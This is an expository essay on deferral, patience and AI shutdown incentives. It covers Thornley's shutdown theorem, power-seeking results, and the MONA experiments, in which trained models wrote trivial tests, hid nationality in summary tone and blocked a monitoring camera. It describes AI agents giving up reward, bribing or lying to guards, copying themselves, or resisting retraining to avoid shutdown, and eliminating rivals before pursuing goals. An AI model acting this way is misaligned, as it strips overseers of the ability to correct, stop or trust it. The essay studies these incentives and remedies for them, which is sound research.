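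This growth can't continue forever, because a town needs a limited amount of water. If the factory's growth fell to 1% a year after a century, the machine should start delivering then. On average, it would supply about twenty times as much water as it would by starting at once, but about six in seven such machines would break down before delivering any. The wait is deferral if the machine cares only about the average, but a town that owns one machine may well object.

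The case for waiting therefore depends on how long growth lasts. In *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, Rendall doubts that ordinary investment pays off over very long periods, and asks whether we would be much better off if the ancient Greeks or Romans had invested more. If returns fade within a few decades, a long-lived agent has no reason to keep reinvesting for centuries.

Charitable donors face a small version of the problem when they can invest their money and give more later. Michael Plant's *The Philanthropist's Paradox* (2017) describes donors who doubt the value of the far future but still seem committed to investing, perhaps until the end of time, even though they can see that this will do no good. Foresight helps a present-biased agent see that waiting will turn out worse than acting now, but it helps these donors less because at each point giving later still looks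 better than giving now.

### Leaving it to a successor

In 2013 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a different problem with almost the same name. An agent's goal is that someone should press a button at some time, and waiting has no benefit. The agent can leave the job to a successor, which may be a later version of itself, and it presses the button only if it can't prove that a successor will.

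If the agent accepts anything its successor could prove, it can reason that the successor will either press the button or hand over to another agent that will, so it leaves the button alone. The successor and every agent after it reason the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

The wine drinker and the lazy immortal are right that waiting one more day would be better. Yudkowsky's agent is wrong about what will happen, because each agent relies on a later one to press the button and none ever does. It resembles the naive agent that expects to connect the pipe tomorrow, but its mistake comes from misplaced trust in a proof rather than from present bias, and it needs a different remedy. Each agent could trust only successors that trust others less than it does, so that the chain must end with an agent that presses the button itself.

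### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to make an agent stop waiting is to give it a deadline. If the machine must press the button by year 100, and faces no danger before then, it will press in year 100. But the operator has to choose the deadline, and faces the same problem the machine did, because year 101 would have been better. A deadline also makes the agent ignore whatever comes afterwards. When Koopmans considered ending the plan for society after a century, the result was "an irrational and arbitrary pile-up of consumption" in the final years, as the society used up its capital. A machine with a deadline might likewise drain the town's well on its last day.

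Steeper discounting keeps the agent from waiting forever only if the payoff's growth rate eventually falls below the total discount rate, λ + ρ. A button worth t³ in year t meets this condition and is best pressed in year 3/(λ + ρ). In the coin game, the agent would have to give each toss less than two-thirds the weight of the one before.

An impatient agent also neglects worthwhile distant benefits. With a ρ of 3% a year, water the town will receive in a century has only 5% of the weight of water today, so the machine might refuse to build a pipeline that would last that long. Hutter objects that any fixed rate introduces an arbitrary time scale. A machine that faces no danger would press the button in year 33 if ρ is 3% and in year 100 if ρ is 1%, and nothing in the problem favours either rate. Power discounting, which uses weights of 1/t^p, avoids a fixed time scale. It would make the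 machine press the original button early, but if p is below 2, the machine would wait for ever to press a button worth t².

If the original button carries no danger, the agent could toss a coin each time the button's value doubles and press if it lands heads. It then has a 1/2 chance of getting 2 units, a 1/4 chance of getting 4, a 1/8 chance of getting 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, even though the agent is practically certain to press at some point.

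But three times out of four, the town would get no more than 4 units. The machine could do better by tossing its first coin only when the button is worth 1,000, and better still by waiting until it is worth a million, so this method has no best version either. And when the coin lands heads, the machine must press the button even though waiting still looks better.

Accepting something close to the best makes sense when the payoff has a ceiling. If the button's value rises through 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 towards 1, seven steps are enough to get more than 99% of the maximum. The choice is harder when the hazard is unknown. Under Sozou's prior, a machine must wait 450 years to get 90% of the highest possible average, and it has only a 10% chance of surviving to press the button. To get half, it must wait 50 years, and its chance of surviving is 50%. In general, the share of the maximum and the chance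 of pressing add up to 100%. A high average therefore depends on a few very long-lived machines, and a town with only one machine might prefer a shorter wait and a lower average.

The ever-improving wine may have no upper limit on its quality to get close to. Pollock and others think you can still rationally settle for drinking it on some very good day. Roy Sorensen, another philosopher, thinks any choice is irrational when a better one is always available. This disagreement may matter little to designers, since both sides can agree that drinking the wine after ten years is better than never drinking it.

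Shiell proposes limiting society's savings differently, by ruling out any plan under which consumption ever falls. A feast would break this rule because leaner years follow it, so nobody has a reason to save for one. Society instead builds up its capital until it reaches the highest level of consumption it can sustain forever. The drawback is that each generation must give up any gain that later ones could not keep. Applied to the water machine, the rule would forbid a flood of water followed by a drought, but it wouldn't determine when the machine should press a button that works only once.

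Lastly, an agent could choose a whole policy at once, instead of deciding each day whether to wait another day. Never pressing is then the worst policy, so the machine has a clear reason to reject it. Rendall uses a similar idea against the postponed feast. If it were right for us to save nearly everything, it would also be right for every later generation in the same position. Everyone would then be poor forever, which no plausible moral theory could require.

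This rules out the worst policy but doesn't identify a best one, since pressing in year 1,001 is still better than pressing in year 1,000. The agent also has to keep to its choice, because when year 1,000 arrives, waiting another year will look better, just as it did in year 999.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) study this difficulty in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* with a puzzle called Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She can safely eat any finite number, but will lose Eden if she eats infinitely many. Each extra slice seems worth eating whatever she does about the others, so she eats them all. If she could bind herself in advance, she would stop after, say, a thousand slices.

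In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham says that Arntzenius and colleagues defend standard decision theory on the grounds that it leads agents to disaster only if they can't bind themselves. Meacham replies that this defence would have surprising consequences in other debates about rational choice, and rejects it. Whoever is right, a machine's designers have to worry about whether it can bind itself. If the machine can rewrite its own instructions, a rule to press in year 1,000 will hold only until it next compares pressing with waiting. A rule it can't rewrite will hold, but the machine will then press in year 1,000 even if it has learned by then that the town needs the water in year 1,010.

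## How long to secure survival before pursuing the goal

The button's value rose while the water machine did nothing. A machine could also spend its early years making itself harder to destroy. People discussing AI online have predicted that a powerful AI will do this once it realises that it could last for millions or even billions of years. It would first eliminate its rivals, because that would never be easier than it is now. It would then settle other planets, so that no single asteroid or solar flare could destroy it, and later other stars, in case of a supernova. It would start on the goal people gave it only after doing all this.

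Such a long wait would count as deferral only if it served the AI's goal. That depends on how many years of work a given amount of safety is worth.

### The longest pause worth taking

A simple model illustrates the trade-off. A machine produces one unit of water a year and has a hazard rate of a. It can instead stop work for T years to strengthen itself. Its hazard stays at a until it finishes, and then drops to b for good. Starting work at once is worth 1/(a + ρ) on average, while starting after the pause is worth e^(−(a+ρ)T)/(b + ρ). The pause is worthwhile if

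T < ln((a + ρ)/(b + ρ)) / (a + ρ)

Suppose the machine can cut its hazard from 1% a year to 0.1%. If ρ is zero, any pause shorter than 230 years is worthwhile. The machine has only a 10% chance of surviving a pause that long, but if it survives, it can expect 1,000 years of work instead of 100. If ρ is 5% a year, the longest worthwhile pause is 2.7 years.

A danger that the machine can't remove has the same effect as impatience. If there is a 5% chance each year that the owner will scrap the machine, however well it protects itself, the limit is again 2.7 years. The table shows the longest worthwhile pause for three successive cuts in the hazard, with each column using a different sum of ρ and the danger that can't be removed.

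| Cut in the removable hazard | Total of 0 | Total of 0.1% a year | Total of 1% a year | Total of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 0.1% | 230 years | 155 years | 30 years | 2.7 years |
| From 0.1% to 0.01% | 2,300 years | 299 years | 8 years | 4 months |
| From 0.01% to 0.001% | 23,000 years | 78 years | 11 months | 13 days |

The plan to settle other planets is even more sensitive to discounting. Suppose an AI on Earth expects to last a million years and could raise that to a hundred million by settling other planets. With no discounting and no other danger, it should be willing to stop work for up to 4.6 million years to settle them. With a ρ of 0.1% a year, it should stop for no more than about one year.

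### Safety work that never ends

After its first cut, the machine has to decide whether to make another. Suppose ρ is zero, every danger is removable and each tenfold cut takes 50 years. The machine will produce 100 units on average if it starts work at once, 607 if it makes one cut first and 5,769 if it makes two. Each further cut multiplies the average by nearly ten, so the machine never starts work. The danger shrinks so quickly that the machine has a 57% chance of surviving forever, but even then the town gets no water.

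The machine should stop preparing when the next cut in risk would take too long. If the first cut takes 50 years and each later one takes twenty times as long as the one before, the machine should make three cuts and then start work. The three cuts take about 21,000 years, and only 3% of such machines would survive them. But if each cut takes only five times as long as the last, the machine should keep making cuts forever, because the longest worthwhile pause grows tenfold with each cut.

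A danger that the machine can't remove also limits how long it should prepare. If floods add 0.1% a year to the hazard whatever the machine does, and each cut takes 50 years, the machine should again make three cuts. It then starts work after 150 years, which it has about an even chance of surviving. A fourth cut would add only nine years to its expected lifespan.

Safety work can also create new dangers. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids. Some of the people most worried about human extinction oppose developing it, because using it for mining or war could send an asteroid towards Earth. An AI that built a fleet of ships to settle other stars might likewise create rivals.

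### When the work should come first

The case for a long pause is much weaker for a one-off goal. Suppose the machine has to build a single pipeline, which takes three years. With a hazard of 1% a year, it has a 97.0% chance of finishing. Spending a year beforehand to cut the hazard to 0.1% raises that to 98.7%, but the cut isn't worthwhile if it takes longer than 2.7 years. In general, if a job takes L years and ρ is zero, preparation is worthwhile only if it takes less than L(1 − b/a) years, which is always less time than the job takes.

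Even this machine might never start building, because a second year of preparation would raise its chance of finishing to 98.9% and every later year would add a little more. With a ρ of just 0.1% a year, it would start after the second cut.

In the model, the thousandth unit of water is also worth as much as the first. If the machine judges its work by the square root of its total output, the longest worthwhile pause to cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.1% falls from 230 years to 115. If instead the town can use only 50 units in total, the longest worthwhile pause falls to about 21 years.

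The town may not last either. If the machine knows the town will be gone in 300 years, the longest worthwhile pause is 75 years. If each year of work also adds a pipe that carries water for as long as the town exists, the limit is about 41 years, because the earliest pipes are used the longest.

Suppose a replacement is ready and would supply 0.8 units a year as soon as the first machine broke down. While the first machine is in its bunker, the town gets nothing and would be better off if that machine broke down. A machine that cares only about the town's water should then pause for at most 103 years, or less than nine years if the replacement would supply 0.99 units.

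If contractors can do the safety work, such as building the bunker, the machine doesn't have to stop laying pipe. Thorstad describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a society divides its workers between producing goods and producing safety. As people get richer, they gain less from extra goods and have more to lose by dying, so the society does best by moving workers towards safety. Under some assumptions, it has a real chance of lasting billions of years while producing both goods and safety.

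A machine's goal may also change during the pause. If each year there is a 2% chance that its engineers give it a different goal, before and after the pause, the longest worthwhile pause falls from 230 years to 12. This might be a reason for the machine to start pursuing its goal sooner, but if it could stop its engineers from retraining it, it would also have a reason to do that as part of securing its survival.

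Rivals can make a long wait less worthwhile. If they take 5% of the remaining customers each year until the machine starts work, the limit falls to 38 years. The machine might instead attack its rivals, which could be quick. Suppose an attack would either destroy the machine or immediately cut its hazard from 1% to 0.1%. With no discounting, the attack is worthwhile on average if it has more than a 10% chance of success. With a discount rate ρ of 5% a year, it would need more than an 85% chance. The prediction that a long-lived AI would attack its rivals first therefore depends heavily on how patient the AI is, and on whether it has other goals that such an attack would damage.

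### Playing safe early and gambling late

In many jobs, an agent's ordinary decisions affect whether it can continue. A trader's losses, for example, may bankrupt the firm. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study such jobs using *survival bandits* in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. A bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain payoffs. In a survival bandit, the agent also has a budget that changes with each reward or loss, and it must stop for good if the budget reaches zero. The agent knows how many rounds there are and tries to maximise its total reward, with no separate goal of surviving or avoiding risk.

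An agent that runs out of budget loses all the rewards it could have earned in later rounds, so it has a reason to be cautious. But it can never lose more than it has, which gives it a reason to gamble when its budget is small.

In the main example, an AI assistant is talking to a user whose patience is the budget. A satisfied user adds 10 to the budget, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20, and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant has three possible replies.

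| Reply | Possible results | Average reward | Average in the last round with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

When plenty of patience remains, the assistant should give the moderate answer. In the last round with a budget of 10, it should give the very detailed answer, because a loss of 100 would take away only the 10 it has left.

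An assistant with a small budget should ask questions if many rounds remain. Two very detailed answers would raise its budget from 10 to 30, with about a 10% chance of ending the conversation. Asking questions would take eleven rounds to raise the budget above 20, and each question earns about 6 units less than a moderate answer. Asking questions is therefore worthwhile only if roughly a hundred or more rounds remain. Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated the best policy and found that the assistant stopped choosing the very detailed answer at a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

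An assistant with a long planning horizon may therefore put off being helpful to keep the conversation going. It eventually starts giving moderate answers, because once its budget is above 20, one bad moderate answer can't use it up. The paper proves that in any such game, an agent with a large enough budget will choose the action with the highest average reward. The assistant soon gains very little from extra safety, unlike the machine that kept making itself safer, which could always multiply its future output by ten.

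In another of the paper's simulations, a game with ten actions and randomly generated payoffs, agents with small budgets also gambled when the game was short and gave up rewards for safety when it was long. Another game offered a choice between a certain payment of 1 and a coin toss to win or lose 10. An agent with a budget of 1 and three rounds to play finishes with 6.88 on average if it starts with the coin toss and 6.50 if it starts with the certain payment. With ten rounds, it should take the certain payment first.

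The researchers also described this last game to five language models from 2024 and 2025. With ten rounds, every model chose the certain payment. With three rounds, the three models built to reason at length chose the coin toss, but they chose the certain payment when told to answer quickly. The researchers present this as a demonstration, not a statistical result. The prompt told the models to maximise their returns, so their answers mostly reflect whether they could work out the best move, and even a correct answer could come from faulty reasoning. For example, in the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted a loss of 10 for a player who had only 1 to lose.

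The results suggest that an AI given a short, fixed life to stop it from protecting itself for centuries may gamble at other people's expense near the end. A disastrous answer still harms the user after the conversation is over. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million would change nothing for an assistant with a budget of 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that designers can instead add a reward for a safe alternative, if some action never leads to the disaster. Asking for more detail is such an action here. Their results assume a single resource and an agent that knows all the odds, so they apply less to an AI that has to discover what could end its work.

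### Astronomical waste

People face the same choice about humanity's future. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asks how much delay in settling space is worth accepting to make human extinction less likely. The group of galaxies that includes ours has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

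Despite this seemingly overwhelming case for speed, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future could last a billion years, one percentage point of it is ten million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the wiki entry *astronomical waste*, later writers often use the term for a future lost altogether rather than one that starts late.

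The argument requires that distant lives count almost as much as present ones. Bostrom allows for some discounting, but even a small constant rate would make a delay of ten million years too long to justify. If ρ is 0.1% a year, a 1% better chance of reaching the same future is worth a delay of only about ten years. That may still be enough to favour safety over speed when the choice is between launching a technology now and testing it for another year.

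Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* raises a different objection, one that applies even without discounting. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of dying out every century, and each century of survival is equally valuable. Removing all of this century's risk would add 20 percentage points to humanity's chance of reaching the next one. But from then on humanity would last only five centuries on average, counting the one in which it dies out. The safety work would therefore be worth only a fifth of five centuries, or one century. The result is the same for any constant risk, because a lower risk makes the expected future longer but leaves less danger to remove.

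The result changes if safety lasts. In the same model, cutting the risk by 90% in every future century would be worth 45 centuries. The water machine's bunker gives it that kind of safety, but Thorstad doubts that people alive today could lower the risk for so long.

Many people who worry about extinction believe the danger is high now but will soon fall. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend, so it makes sense for her to give up a great deal to survive it. The other will be safe only after a year and will almost certainly die first, so he should enjoy the time he has. In Thorstad's calculations, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1% a century. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

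*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that even if extinction risk is constant, it might be much lower than 0.1% a year. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that an earlier estimate by Nicholas Stern was at least ten times too high. If we give equal weight to yearly risks of 0.1% and 0.01%, humanity's expected future is 5,500 years, compared with about 1,800 if we use the average of the two rates. The lower rate accounts for most of the 5,500 years, as it does for a machine that doesn't know its own hazard. Still, 5,500 years is far too short to justify a delay of millions of years.

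How long to wait also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom notes that people who care mainly about those already alive should put more weight on speed, since those now alive may die before new technology can save them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to AI far more capable than people. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that such an AI could use medicine to raise this to 1,400 years. If the only alternative were never to build it, launching it at once would lengthen the average life as long as its chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

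Waiting can make the launch safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. If the risk of disaster starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about nine years, which leaves a 19% risk at launch. If the initial risk is 20%, the best delay is only about eight months. These delays are far shorter than ten million years largely because the model counts only people already alive, and AI safety research doesn't slow their ageing.

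People who expected to live longer would lose less by waiting. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a safer launch. Similarly, the young can accept a longer wait than the old. The paper leaves out future generations, whose interests would bring back the argument for much longer delays. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, describes the paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

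Bostrom also considers how a delay might never end. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may reasonably prefer to wait a few decades, and their successors will then have the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but that the danger is greater if one actor controls the timing. An AI that began by eliminating its rivals would have that control, and no competitors would remain to push it to act sooner.

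## Why patient agents pay to avoid shutdown, and how designers can limit this

If the water machine spends decades strengthening itself, the town may try to switch it off. The machine could accept this or spend time and materials on preventing it. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

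Thornley's Third Theorem suggests that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control whether it shuts down later. Designers therefore may not be able to rely on an agent leaving its shutdown button alone just because interfering with it takes effort. For example, a machine that lays pipe loses an hour of work for every hour it spends guarding its button, but a patient enough machine may accept that loss.

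### Giving up fifty facts to keep running

Thornley imagines an agent that aims to discover facts. It can discover either 50 facts today and none tomorrow, or none today and 101 tomorrow. Even a modestly patient agent should choose the second option.

Now suppose people plan to switch the agent off tonight, and it could stop them by using all of today's resources. If it ignores the plan, it discovers 50 facts today and is switched off. If it stops them, it discovers nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow. Thornley assumes that a day of running without finding anything is worth the same to the agent as a day of being off. The choice is therefore the same as before, and the agent gives up 50 facts to prevent its shutdown.

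An agent needs little patience to make this trade. If it discounts exponentially, a γ above about 0.5 a day is enough. With a γ of 0.99, it would give up as many as 99 facts today to get the 101 tomorrow.

### The conditions and the proof

The theorem also covers agents that don't discount exponentially. Thornley writes each possible life as a list of how well the agent does at each step, such as ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, and assumes five things about the agent:

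- *Option set independence*: its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- *Pareto indifference*: it doesn't care which of two lives it gets if they have the same numbers at every step and end at the same time.
- *Completeness*: given any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
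- *Patience*: it would give up an amount e now to gain k × e later, and would refuse an extra e now if it had to lose l × e later.

The proof compares carrying on, ⟨i, j⟩, with stopping after the first step, ⟨i, shutdown⟩. By completeness, there are three cases.

If the agent prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, then because it is patient and prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, it also prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, by transitivity. It will therefore give up e at the first step if this prevents the shutdown and leads to the larger payoff, j + ke.

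If the agent prefers to stop, it prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩. Because it is patient, it also prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩. By transitivity, it prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it will give up e at the first step to shut down before the second.

If the agent is exactly indifferent, any improvement breaks the tie, so both results follow. The same steps work for longer lives. A more patient agent needs less in return for waiting, so k and l are smaller. The same later gain therefore justifies a larger sacrifice now.

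An agent can act on the preferences the theorem describes only if it can affect the shutdown button. It also needs something to gain. The fact-finder gives up 50 facts because 101 more are available tomorrow, but it would not give up 50 for 40.

### Paying to shut down

An agent in the second case gives up reward to be shut down sooner. Suppose the fact-finder loses a point for every false claim it publishes, and expects to score 5 today and −20 tomorrow. With a γ of 0.9, the two days are worth 5 − 18 = −13, so the agent would give up today's 5 points to be off by tomorrow. AIXI also prefers death when all its rewards are negative.

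Thornley also counts it as a failure if an agent tries to get its shutdown button pressed, because such an agent might frighten people into pressing it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad drops the requirement that agents not do this, because designers may want an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

### Whether an order to stop makes a difference

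Thorstad argues that an AI could prefer to keep running and still stop when someone asks, just as a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it but drops it when told to.

A request to shut down could change the agent's preference in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on would do harm, which lowers the value the agent expects from its later steps. The theorem still applies, but the agent may now prefer to stop. Second, the agent might dislike disobedience in itself. It would then care about how it avoided a shutdown as well as what it achieved afterwards, so the list of numbers would have to include a penalty for disobedience.

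Thornley doubts that designers could be sure of training such a dislike. If they penalise an agent whenever it blocks someone's path to the button, it may learn only to keep out of the way, and could still build a decoy button, make threats or copy itself elsewhere. The dislike might also be too weak to withstand an unusually good opportunity. A patient agent would have reason to devote a lot of resources to finding ways to avoid shutdown that its training had missed.

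Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. This conflicts with Thornley's position less than it seems to, because Thornley wants assurance that an agent will never interfere with the shutdown button, while Thorstad asks whether there is good reason to expect a disaster. An agent might be unlikely to cause a disaster even if nobody could guarantee its obedience.

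### What most possible goals favour

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) start with the agent's surroundings instead of its preferences. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always follows the best plan. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. If one action is best in more of the shuffled versions than another, they say optimal plans "tend" to take it.

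For example, an agent can switch itself off permanently or enter a hallway that leads to nine rooms, where it can stay in whichever room it likes best. The off state, the hallway and each room have independent random rewards between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters, so switching off is better half the time. As γ approaches 1, only the final destination matters, and the off state is the best of the ten possible destinations one time in ten. In general, the chance that switching off is best is 0.5 − 0.4γ, so a more patient agent is more likely to stay on.

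Turner and colleagues prove two main results. The first, which holds for every γ, is that optimal plans tend to keep options open when the futures available after one action include an exact copy of those available after the other. This condition is hard to meet. The second result applies to more environments but requires a γ of 1, when the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Optimal plans then tend not to end in any single state that the agent can't leave, such as being off. In Pac-Man, for instance, avoiding the ghosts is optimal under most ways of assigning rewards, because a dead player stays in one state while a living one can reach thousands of others.

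They define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals, and prove that an action which leads to more power when γ is 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether optimal plans also tend to include that action. They conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents". Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to many decision procedures that fall short of perfect planning.

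### Counting sheep

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects that the result depends on treating shutdown as a single state. Designers could replace that state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland had 90 states and the hallway still led to nine rooms, a very patient agent with random rewards would choose Dreamland ten times out of eleven.

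If this is right, designers can easily make an agent harmless. But it may be wrong because one sheep is much like another, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do and can't show that agents will avoid shutdown either. The way of counting probably also explains why Gallow found that the odds of survival were no better than even. Gallow assigned random desires to whole worlds, and worlds without Sia can differ from one another in as many ways as worlds with her.

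Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about trained agents from shuffled rewards. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 was not close to having those values swapped. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage dangerous power-seeking.

These objections seriously weaken the case for expecting a randomly chosen agent to avoid shutdown. They matter less for an agent with a known job, such as the water machine, because Thornley's theorem applies to the preferences the agent actually has, no matter how many other goals it could have had.

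### Avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking control

An agent can make itself harder to switch off without disempowering people, for example by hiding a spare battery. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' proofs concern resistance to shutdown, while fears of catastrophe concern disempowerment. To connect the two, one would have to show that the agent needed to disempower people to stay on, and that it would accept the harm this did to its other goals. Gallow points out that disempowering people might even leave the agent with fewer options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

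Tarsney defends part of the argument by defining power differently, as the range of results an agent could bring about. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, so it loses no options by surviving and usually gains some. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that only adds options. If the new position improves its options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

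But most real choices add some options and remove others. Suppose the world could turn out in four ways. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 50%, leaving the others at one in six each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should choose the first position, while an agent that likes only one should choose the second. So if we don't know what an agent wants, we can't predict its choice by asking which position gives it more power.

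Nearly absolute power would be attractive to an agent with almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument is more predictive for an AI with a realistic chance of gaining such power than for one with many comparable rivals.

One person can have great power without leaving others with less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend therefore has complete power over the pizza. Power becomes contested when people want different things and won't give way, as when a town wants to switch off a machine that acts to keep itself running.

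### Making the agent impatient

Thornley suggests training agents with rewards that shrink with delay, so that they will give up less to control their shutdown. Suppose the water machine delivers one unit of water a day, and its only danger is that its owner will switch it off tonight. It could permanently prevent this by bribing a guard with water from its tank that it would otherwise deliver today. The table shows the largest bribe each version of the machine would give, and how much weight it gives to later payoffs. The last two machines don't discount, but their goal includes only water delivered before a fixed date.

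| Design | Largest bribe, in units | Weight of a payoff in 30 days | Weight of a payoff in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ of 0.999 a day | 999 | 97% | 69% |
| γ of 0.99 a day | 99 | 74% | 3% |
| γ of 0.9 a day | 9 | 4% | 0% |
| Goal ends after 365 days | 365 | 100% | 100% |
| Goal ends after 30 days | 30 | 100% | 0% |

If the guard demands 20 units, the machine with a γ of 0.9 will let its owner switch it off, while the one with a γ of 0.99 will pay. But the first machine is much less useful, because it won't take on a month-long project unless the result is worth about 24 times what it could achieve today.

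Thornley offers no tests of this method, but in Lamont and colleagues' simulation, an agent that never waited for the large reward earned about a fortieth as much as a patient one. Designers also have to consider the length of a step, because if an agent acts once a second and has a γ of 0.9 per action, a delay of under seven seconds halves a reward's weight.

Impatience protects the owner only if interfering with the switch would always require the machine to give up more than it is willing to. A capable machine might find a method that requires giving up almost nothing, such as lying to the guard, and every machine in the table would use such a method. The machine might also turn out to be more patient than the discounting of its training rewards implies.

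### Ending the goal on a fixed date

A machine whose goal ends after 30 days will pay a bribe of up to 30 units on its first day to avoid shutdown. An exponential discounter with a γ of 0.97 would pay about the same, but would give a payoff on day 30 only 40% of its full weight. A fixed end date therefore keeps the machine more useful on short jobs, but the machine gives no weight to water delivered on day 31.

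If the machine's goal ends after a year, the most it would give up to avoid shutdown also falls over time, from 365 units on the first day to 7 with a week left. The owner therefore has the least protection just after switching the machine on, when nobody has seen much of its behaviour.

The goal should refer to a calendar date. If the goal instead covers all the water delivered until the machine's contract expires, the machine has a reason to get its contract extended, by persuasion or by fraud. As the date approaches, the machine may also take risks whose harms would come after it. The agents in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' simulations gambled this way when they had small budgets and few rounds left.

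An owner who wants a machine to build a pipeline that will carry water for a century could reward the machine before its shutdown date. An engineer would inspect the finished pipe, estimate how much water it will carry, and credit the machine with that amount. The machine would then have a reason to build a pipe that lasts, but no reason to stay running while the pipe is in use.

### Rewarding each step as it happens

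Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried a similar idea in *MONA*, a training method whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an action if high rewards follow at any later step. MONA considers only the reward for the step itself, but this includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make that judgement without seeing the outcome.

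MONA is a training method designed to stop an AI from cheating over several steps. The MONA paper doesn't test the method with a shutdown button, but it proves that an agent trained this way has no incentive, when choosing an action, to influence any later state or reward. Whether the agent is running tomorrow is part of a later state, so the training itself should give it no reason to keep itself running.

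In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that bad code would pass. With MONA, its code scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, and they penalised the model for mentioning nationality. The model with ordinary training hid the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The MONA model did not use nationality, and made about as many correct decisions as is possible without it.

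The third experiment comes closest to testing a shorter planning horizon. An agent in a small simulated world was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. Agents trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score with both. Agents trained over a single step didn't cheat, but they became less reliable at the task as the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate. Even with very inaccurate judgements, agents trained over some intermediate horizon did the task well without cheating.

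MONA's drawback is that an agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

With this method, an agent still gains by misleading the overseer about its current step, or by cheating within that step, for example by writing code that simply contains the expected answers. A model may also have goals from another part of its training. Cheating also returns if approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the model learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary.

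The overseer could also teach a machine to protect itself. For example, an engineer might approve of armour because it makes the pipeline more likely to be finished. The machine would then learn to build armour, even though it was never trained to plan beyond a single step.

### No preference between a short life and a long one

Another approach is to build an agent that doesn't care how long it lives but still cares what it does in the time it has. Making it exactly indifferent between short and long lives won't achieve this. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer within each kind of life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between the two lives in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more,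 it prefers one life to the other, so it has a reason to care about the shutdown button.

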